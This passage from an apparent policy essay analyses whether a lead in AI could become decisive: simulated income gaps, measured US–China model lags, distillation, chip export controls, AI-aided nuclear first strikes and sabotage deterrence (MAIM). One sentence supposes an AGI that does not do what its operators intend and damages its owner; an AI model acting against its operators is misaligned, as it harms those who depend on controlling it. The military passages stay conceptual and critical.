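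Sytsma tested two policies that a follower might use once the leader's income had reached five times its own. "Full-stack denial" means restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and slowing its construction of AI infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on access to platforms. He applied these policies only to runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap.

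| Policy | Hundredfold gaps prevented, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gaps prevented, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against reinvestment because it disrupts several steps in the same feedback loop. In an intelligence explosion, however, the gap widens mainly because of AI research itself, and most denial measures act on what happens after that research. When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap in an explosion, it delayed the gap by an average of only 1.3 years.

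Part of this result comes from how Sytsma defined the policies. Strong denial lowers *λx* by only 0.06, while *λx* in an explosion can be as high as 0.50. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.50, only about one explosion in eight is weak enough for that change to make *λx* negative. A policy that cut the leader off from most of its chips might reduce *λx* much more. Another weakness is that the figures for runs without an explosion rest on only about 80 runs.

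Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. In runs with explosions, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold income gaps if it began while the gap was still small, about twice as many as if it began when the gap was fivefold. But in the other runs, strong denial prevented three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial when both began at a fivefold gap, and starting strong denial earlier made little difference.

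The follower could carry out such a policy only if it controlled something that the leader needed. Most real export controls on AI chips are the leader's restrictions on the follower. In the model, the follower also loses nothing by using these policies, and the leader never retaliates. A government that acted at the first sign of a gap would risk a trade war over a lead that might have faded by itself.

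### What the model leaves out

In the model, AI can replace all human labour, and each extra unit of AI labour adds as much as the one before. Sytsma also models AI as an imperfect substitute and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, because the remaining need for people matters less as AI labour becomes abundant.

That reassurance holds only if people and AI are fairly easy to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3 in their model of automation. If the figure for human and AI labour were also 0.3, doubling AI labour from 10 to 20 units per person would raise effective labour by less than 0.2 percent, compared with about 90 percent under perfect substitution. At such a low elasticity, a lead in deployment would add almost nothing to income, and the feedback loops that depend on income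 would stall.

Sytsma also assumes that AGI does what its operators intend. If it didn't, the feedback that widened the leader's lead would also leave the leader more exposed to any damage the AGI caused.

The model uses income per head, which complicates comparison with the United States and China. Because China has about four times as many people, a hundredfold American lead in income per head would mean about twenty-five times China's total output, while a Chinese lead of the same size would mean about four hundred times America's. American income per head is also already about six times China's at market exchange rates, more than the fivefold gap at which the follower acts in the simulations. China has narrowed that gap greatly since the 1980s, so a large income gap does not by itself show that the follower can no longer catch up.

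The model leaves out third countries and changing alliances. Third countries could sell equipment to the follower, buy its AI or side with it against the leader. They could also withhold supplies from the leader. Reinvestment works only if a richer bloc can turn its money into hardware. An American bloc would still need TSMC's chips and ASML's machines, and if those suppliers stopped selling to it, its extra income would buy far fewer chips.

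## How long does a lead in AI last?

The best American AI models are between two and eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, depending on who measures the gap and how. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counts the days since the public could first use a closed model with an equal or better score. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of the current open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4, 2026. That was 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level.

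A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. By December 3, Kimi's had reached 93 days. Launch-day figures therefore make followers look closer than they are on average. They also show no clear trend. The lag at launch was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out 175 days behind, so the American lead over China exists only in closed models.

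Other researchers use different tests. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports tests from April 2026 by CAISI, an AI testing centre within NIST, the American standards agency. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares only hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task models can complete, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private benchmarks. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, so comparisons of open with closed models mostly measure the gap between Chinese and American models.

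| Source | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, late 2026 | 2 to 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, early 2026 | 4 on average |
| Mozilla | Open and closed, by length of task | 4.4 |
| AISI | Open and closed, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, since 2023 | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American, April 2026 | 8 |
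| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lead differ in large part because developers could see the questions on some tests and not others. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, found that it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On a private test of rewriting a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The private results deserve more weight because developers can train for public tests, on purpose or by accident.

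CAISI estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, as if models were students and tasks were exam questions. A model's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)). On NIST's published scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds were about 12.5 times as high. If V4 Pro had a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

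China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A gap that small is compatible with a lag of eight months, because good models all score near the top of an easy test. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, for example, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were only three points apart. The research firm SemiAnalysis divides the history of the gap into eras because a fixed set of benchmarks is misleading over several years.

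Measuring a lag in months can also mislead. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the frontier in early 2026. But on its trend line, the frontier rises about 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of ordinary progress. Both figures can be right because the frontier moves in jumps. A follower may match what the leader had four months ago and still need seven months to match what the leader has now.

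There is no firm evidence that the gap between American and Chinese models is closing or widening overall. In hacking, it narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on an American and British government test in July 2026, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3's successor matched Claude Mythos 5, a June model, on three simulated networks, and concludes that the gap has broadly held. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks it could grow to nine months.

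### How followers catch up

Moonshot has benefited from most of the ways a lead erodes. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Google and Meta before starting the company in 2023. Moonshot also uses published ideas. It trained its 2025 model, Kimi K2, with a version of Muon, a training method that the researcher Keller Jordan described in a December 2024 blog post. OpenAI hired Jordan, but the post remained public. Moonshot worked out how to use Muon on very large models and published its method too.

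A follower can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts for 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange were 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) long, the total would be about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.05 percent of the 15.5 trillion used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2. Distillation on that scale could not supply most of a model's knowledge.

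They could still help in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools, because a few good examples can improve a model a lot at that stage. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters, is a post-trained version of Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it improved most at repeated coding, debugging and tool use. That doesn't prove that Moonshot copied American models to make it, since a company can produce its own training examples.

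A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data. If the committee is right, Chinese companies would fall further behind once they lost access. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is also better for catching up than for overtaking, because the leader's answers contain few examples of anything the leader can't do.

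Theft could transfer more at once. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese companies. Someone who stole a finished model would not have to train it, and the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit on one hard drive.

Rivals don't have to steal a model whose weights are open. According to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, most Chinese labs publish their weights, and wide adoption then helps them improve the models. India or Brazil can run Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as Moonshot can, so in models alone the American lead over most of the world is about as short as its lead over China.

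### What is hard to copy

Downloading a model is much easier than running it for millions of people. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.5 terabytes, so a single copy needs at least 19 of Nvidia's H100 chips to hold them. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, so it could run about seven times as many copies of the same model and get more work done with AI, even if the two countries' best models tied on benchmarks.

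Chipmaking technology takes even longer to copy. The most advanced chip factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with very short wavelengths of light. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and took until 2019 to get the machines into high-volume production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The former ASML engineers could bring their knowledge, but not access to ASML's suppliers of mirrors and lasers.

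Live feedback from users may become another advantage that a follower can't easily copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training continuously on this feedback. A company that publishes weights for others to run sees less of what users do with them.

Companies also have models that outsiders cannot use and therefore cannot copy. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The real gap is the public gap plus the time the leader waits before releasing a model, minus the time the follower waits. If the public gap is three months, American labs wait five months and Chinese labs wait two, the real gap is six months. Chinese labs could be holding models back too, but they have more to gain from releasing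 theirs quickly while they are trying to win users.

### Have chip export controls slowed China down?

In October 2022 the Biden administration in effect banned selling China Nvidia's best AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. The rule covered chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. A new rule in October 2023 stopped those sales, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H100's computing power but more memory. Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory itself in December 2024.

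The Trump administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. It halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 it agreed to allow sales of the much better H200 for a 25 percent share. A January 2026 rule set up case-by-case licences for the H200 but kept the ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the chips Washington allowed. In late November 2026 Ahmed still listed export controls among the main pressures on Chinese labs.

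US export controls on chips have limited China's computing power, even counting smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Their effect on Chinese models is less clear. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and in hacking the gap narrowed while the controls were in force. This may be because the early rules left large loopholes and chips bought before each new rule remained useful for years. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with free access to chips. However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which suggests that Chinese models would have been better without the controls.

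The controls have also hurt American companies. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that export controls on Chinese technology buyers had reduced the market value of the affected American suppliers by about $130 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had spurred Chinese competitors while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 to 50 percent. Huang had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but his argument is plausible, because a company that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips.

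Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips, having set up a national chip fund in 2014, and that Huawei can't sell chips it can't make. A ban on selling finished chips to China gives Huawei customers, but a ban on selling lithography machines and memory stops it from serving them. Huang's argument is therefore a reason to relax the ban on chips, but it gives little reason to relax the ban on machines and memory.

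Both sides could also be right about different years. The controls might hold China back until about 2030 but leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. In that case, they would help the United States only if AI's most important effects came early, so someone who expects AGI in 2028 would have much more reason to support the controls than someone who expects it in 2045.

### What if progress doubles in speed?

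Whether a few months' lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not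 the cause. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence on how long a lead lasts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. If other labs are equally careful, published ideas will help rivals catch up less than they used to.

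Suppose that the follower starts six months behind and that the frontier normally rises 14 index points a year, so the gap is 7 points. The leader then doubles its speed to 28 points a year. What happens next depends on the follower:

| What the follower does | Gap after one year, in points | How long ago the leader was at the follower's level | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
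|---|---|---|---|
| Also doubles its speed | 7 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Copies everything six months later | 14 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Keeps its old speed | 21 | 9 months | 18 months |

In the second case, the lag in months stays the same but represents twice as much progress. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 at about 8 points. The gap in task length also grows. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a leader six months ahead can handle tasks about 2.1 times as long as its follower can. If progress were twice as fast, the same lead would let it handle tasks about 4.5 times as long.

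The third case is the dangerous one for the follower, but the usual measure of lag, how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, would partly hide the danger. By that measure the follower is only nine months behind, but it needs another year and a half to reach the leader's current level. After a year, the gap would be about 11 points instead of 21 with METR's lower figure of 1.3, and 35 with its upper figure of 3.

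So far, the public figures don't fit the third case. Anthropic's acceleration had lasted about a year by October 2026, long enough for a six-month lag to grow to nine. Yet the measured lags mostly held steady or shrank, and Mozilla finds a shorter doubling time for open models, 3.9 months. Chinese labs have probably sped up too, perhaps because they use AI, including American models, in their own research. But METR also looked at data on unreleased models, and a lead in those would not show up in public comparisons.

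### What would show that a lead had become durable?

If the gap in points on private tests kept growing through several American and Chinese releases, that would be better evidence of a widening American lead than one more record-breaking American model. A single record would not be enough, since the frontier has always moved in jumps. The evidence would be stronger still if an evaluator with access like METR's found that American labs were accelerating and Chinese labs were not.

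The campaign against distillation will also test how much Chinese labs depend on copying American models. If American companies cut them off and the lag then grows for a year or more, copying must have accounted for much of how close they had been, and the lead would last as long as the cut-off worked. If the lag stays the same, Chinese labs can keep up without copying. Evaluators could also publish when unreleased models first reached a given score, which would reveal a hidden lead without revealing how anyone achieved it.

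The simplest way to measure the American lead is to time how long a Chinese lab takes to match an American score. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, against 337 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese labs are no more than eight months behind, one of them should reach 368 by August 2027. If none has done so by February 2028, the lag will have passed 14 months, the longest that Epoch AI has found since 2023.

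## Could the leader overpower nuclear-armed rivals, and would they wait?

A country with a lead of a year or two in AI could stay ahead for much longer if it used that lead to disarm its rivals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that the leader's chance of gaining such an advantage depends on how long the step to superintelligence takes compared with the leader's head start. A leader that is months ahead will finish before anyone else begins if the step takes weeks, but several countries will go through it together if it takes decades. A leader that used its advantage to prevent every later challenge would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with one decision-maker at the top.

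*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state with superintelligence will overpower all others. Supporters of this doctrine expect automated research to widen that state's lead and new weapons to let it neutralise opponents with little loss to itself. They also assume that it can control what it has built.

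In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the leader in AI could overpower its rivals, and he compares its advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition, 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, beat the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's.

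Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would be decisive even against states that have them. In his account, better sensors would find their submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage their missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

### Why nuclear weapons protect weaker states

A state has second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explains that this capability lets a weak state hold off a strong one, because a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion.

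Fearon compares conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, in which strength usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger rival. If that stayed true, an economic boom from AGI would give the leader little power over a nuclear rival's vital interests.

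Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered whether AI could remove this protection in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, and explained their reasoning in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons before launch (what strategists call a splendid first strike), cut off the launch orders, or shoot the missiles down in flight.

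### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile silos don't move, so an attacker already knows where they are. Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are quiet enough that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine found.

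Winter-Levy doubts this would be reliable enough. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most can't operate for long. Rivals could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their navies can protect them. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries could move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China.

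Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed recent argument on the other side in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks that cost, rather than physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach, and that AI could remove this obstacle by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites could look for the wakes of moving submarines in any weather. Satellites with lasers could find stationary submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and drones would track the submarines once found.

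The laser part of this plan looks doubtful. In water that absorbs or scatters 5 percent of the light every metre, a pulse that travelled 200 metres down and 200 metres back would return with about a billionth of its strength. Submarines can also weaken their wakes by going slower or deeper. But submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

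AI is more promising for finding mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry nuclear missiles in Russia and China. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. Faster analysis would shrink the area an attacker had to bomb. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. If the last sighting is 30 minutes old when the warheads arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, and covering that circle takes at least (20/3)², or about 44, warheads. If the sighting is only 10 minutes old, the minimum falls to about five.

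The defender can use the same arithmetic, since doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the number of warheads needed. Decoy trucks and netting over roads are cheaper, and neither requires advanced AI. RAND researcher Edward Geist expects AI to help the defender as well. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he thinks AI could work as a "fog of war machine", making deception more effective and so helping deterrence to hold.

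### Cutting off the order to retaliate

The American nuclear command network alone includes more than 150 systems, from satellites that detect missile launches to flying command posts. Some states have bunkers 700 metres underground, which a direct nuclear hit would probably not destroy. AI can do little to help an attacker break through that much rock, so hacking is the more plausible way to disable a rival's command network.

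Winter-Levy considers hacking the biggest uncertainty about attacks on command networks. Pimpale thinks that an attacker could probably not hack an early-warning system outright. But he argues that AI could help an attacker delay or confuse such a system, and cites as evidence Anthropic's Mythos, which is good at finding flaws in software. A short delay might be enough if the attacker's missiles were already on their way. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine can cover 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes.

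An attacker would need lasting access to the rival's network, and the rival might discover the intrusion and take it for the start of a war. The same risk would prevent the attacker from testing its software on the real network. Fearon adds that states can disconnect more of these systems from outside networks, and that an attack would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

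Killing a rival's leaders or cutting off their communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

### Shooting down what is left

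Aschenbrenner supports his claim about missile defence with Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent of about 300 missiles and drones. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads fired at American cities would get through.

Intercontinental missiles are also much harder to stop. They travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, arrive within half an hour, and can release decoys that look like warheads to radar. Winter-Levy says that a system able to block North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, might cost the United States around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but only with good data on the decoys, and rivals could falsify their missile tests to mislead it.

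Pimpale's answer concerns the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other spends to stop it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the attacker would run out first. The leader could then keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to shoot down the missiles that survived its first strike.

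That comparison leaves out the fact that interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment most are too far from a given launch site to help. If one in 500 were close enough, the leader would need 500 interceptors for every missile the rival could fire at once from the same area. At $100,000 each, those 500 would cost $50 million. Intercontinental missiles also cost tens of millions of dollars each, so the two sides might spend roughly the same amount.

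Pimpale's example also assumes that the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper, although he forecasts only that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. Even a tenfold saving is uncertain. At the two rocket companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration for another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, mainly manufacturing and materials, by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale argues, however, that many purchased components are expensive mostly because of the research and testing behind them. For example, a device that satellites use to work out their orientation can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

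Even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. A leader would have to be confident of finding those devices as well.

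### Would the leader be confident enough to try?

Suppose a rival has 100 mobile launchers and six submarines, and the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 106 is 0.99¹⁰⁶, or about 34 percent. With a 99.9 percent chance for each, it rises to about 90 percent. In practice, the chances would not be independent. A clever decoy could fool the leader's AI about many weapons at once, so a strike that failed might leave many of them intact.

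Let *q* be the chance that the rival retaliates, *G* what the leader gains from a successful strike and *L* what it loses to retaliation. Attacking is better than doing nothing only if (1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, or *q* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the leader counts the loss of several cities as 20 times the gain from disarming the rival, *q* must be below about 4.8 percent. A leader with a 90 percent chance of preventing retaliation would therefore hold back.

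The limit rises if the leader thinks waiting is dangerous too. If it expects to lose *W* by not attacking, the limit becomes (*G* + *W*)/(*G* + *L*). If *W* is five times *G*, the leader would accept up to a 29 percent chance of retaliation. A government might therefore strike out of fear when it would not strike for gain alone. Fearon likewise thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will go first.

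Nobody could measure *q* in advance, because a rehearsal would look like an attack. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to decide whether to believe the claim. If there were a 5 percent chance that China had fooled the system well enough to save some missiles, *q* would be at least 5 percent, however good the sensors were.

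An imperfect capability could still be useful in bargaining. Many academics think destroying 90 percent of a rival's arsenal is little better than destroying half, since what is left could still devastate the attacker. American governments have long favored damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is far better than losing 20. If a rival believed that AI had reduced America's likely losses that much, it would take American threats more seriously, and the United States could bid higher in Fearon's auction. This shift in bargaining power would not require an attack, and it seems more likely than a perfect first strike.

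Very fast progress in AI would weaken many of these arguments, because countermeasures take time. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but might not notice that the United States had become much better at analysing data it already had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that this could create dangerous periods in which a rival was vulnerable without knowing it, but they expect military and political institutions to slow the leader down even then.

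Fearon also concedes that he has no answer to some imagined abilities, such as AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He compares such arguments to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. That complaint is fair, but it does not rule out superintelligence inventing something nobody has thought of. The case for deterrence is therefore stronger for the next generation or two of AI than for systems that compress a century of research into a few years.

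### What rivals could do in the meantime

The simplest response to a growing American lead is to build more weapons. China has been doing this, though for other reasons. The Pentagon estimates that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. An attack that destroyed 90 percent of them would have left about 20 in 2020 and more than 60 in 2024. Pimpale expects building more weapons to work at first but to fail if AI lets the leader build counters more cheaply than its rivals can build weapons.

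Rivals could also ally. If Russia and China promised to retaliate for each other, the United States would have to disarm both at once. If the chances of success were independent, a 90 percent chance against each would mean an 81 percent chance of disarming both. The two countries already cooperate to some extent. Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile early-warning system. But a promise to retaliate for each other might be hard to believe, because each government would be risking its own cities for the other.

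Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, steal what it could and then apply the technology better. China would then have a reason to leave American data centres alone. It might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI that a private company had built.

Some ways of protecting an arsenal make accidental war more likely. A state that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers decide when to launch, or hand part of the decision to AI. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways if they aren't confident in their second-strike capability. The usual safeguard is a promise to keep a human in control of any launch, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that nuclear states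 haven't agreed on what this means and have no way to enforce it.

A rival that could neither catch up nor feel safe might attack before the leader finished. Mueller calls this preventive attack, a term that covers cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 shows that a government may start a war it will probably lose if it thinks its position will only get worse.

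States have mostly used preventive attacks against much weaker opponents. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, although China had not yet tested a bomb. This record suggests that a nuclear power would hesitate to bomb another's data centres, though no government has faced a rival it expected to become unbeatable.

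### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose turning the threat of sabotage into a stable form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would know this and so would not try. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt was chief executive of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

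*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the threatened responses as an escalation ladder, running from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest response gives the other side a chance to back down. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make the ladder clear in advance, build large data centres far from cities and let rivals verify what they are doing.

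Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an obvious attack, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival succeeds, based on intelligence that may be wrong. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on this difficulty. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing, and a better algorithm may leave no physical trace.

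False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one large training run in 50 is a real bid for superintelligence, and a spy agency recognises 90 percent of the real ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 49, so nearly three in four alarms would be false. Each false alarm could lead to an attack on a nuclear power.

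It is also unclear what should count as a bid for dominance. For example, the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic happened gradually, inside a company whose customers include much of the business world. There was never an obvious line for a rival to defend. A government could announce a line in advance, but Mueller notes that an opponent can then safely go right up to it.

Finally, limited sabotage may not delay a rival enough, and more extensive sabotage may start a war. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. A developer can likewise restart a sabotaged training run from a saved copy. Stopping the United States for long would require attacks on many sites, and Washington might respond with force. Wildeford, among others, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence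 in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into a permanent advantage. If they are right, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and stabilising measures can only make those threats safer. A defender of MAIM could add that deterrence does not need certainty, since an American company might accept inspections if it thought there was even a modest chance of losing a $50 billion data centre.

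This reply is a good argument for inspections, hotlines and remote data centres, but a weaker argument for relying on MAIM to stop anyone. The threat is most believable against a project that is concentrated in one place and hard to rebuild. Rivals would also have to carry out the threat early, but evidence that a project is dangerous will usually come late.

### Making it safer to come second

Frelinger and Mueller take nearly the opposite approach in their "AGI Rideout" strategy. Cold War planners made deterrence more stable by building forces that could ride out a nuclear attack, so that no president had to launch at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller similarly want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to rapidly evolving AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster whoever gets ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

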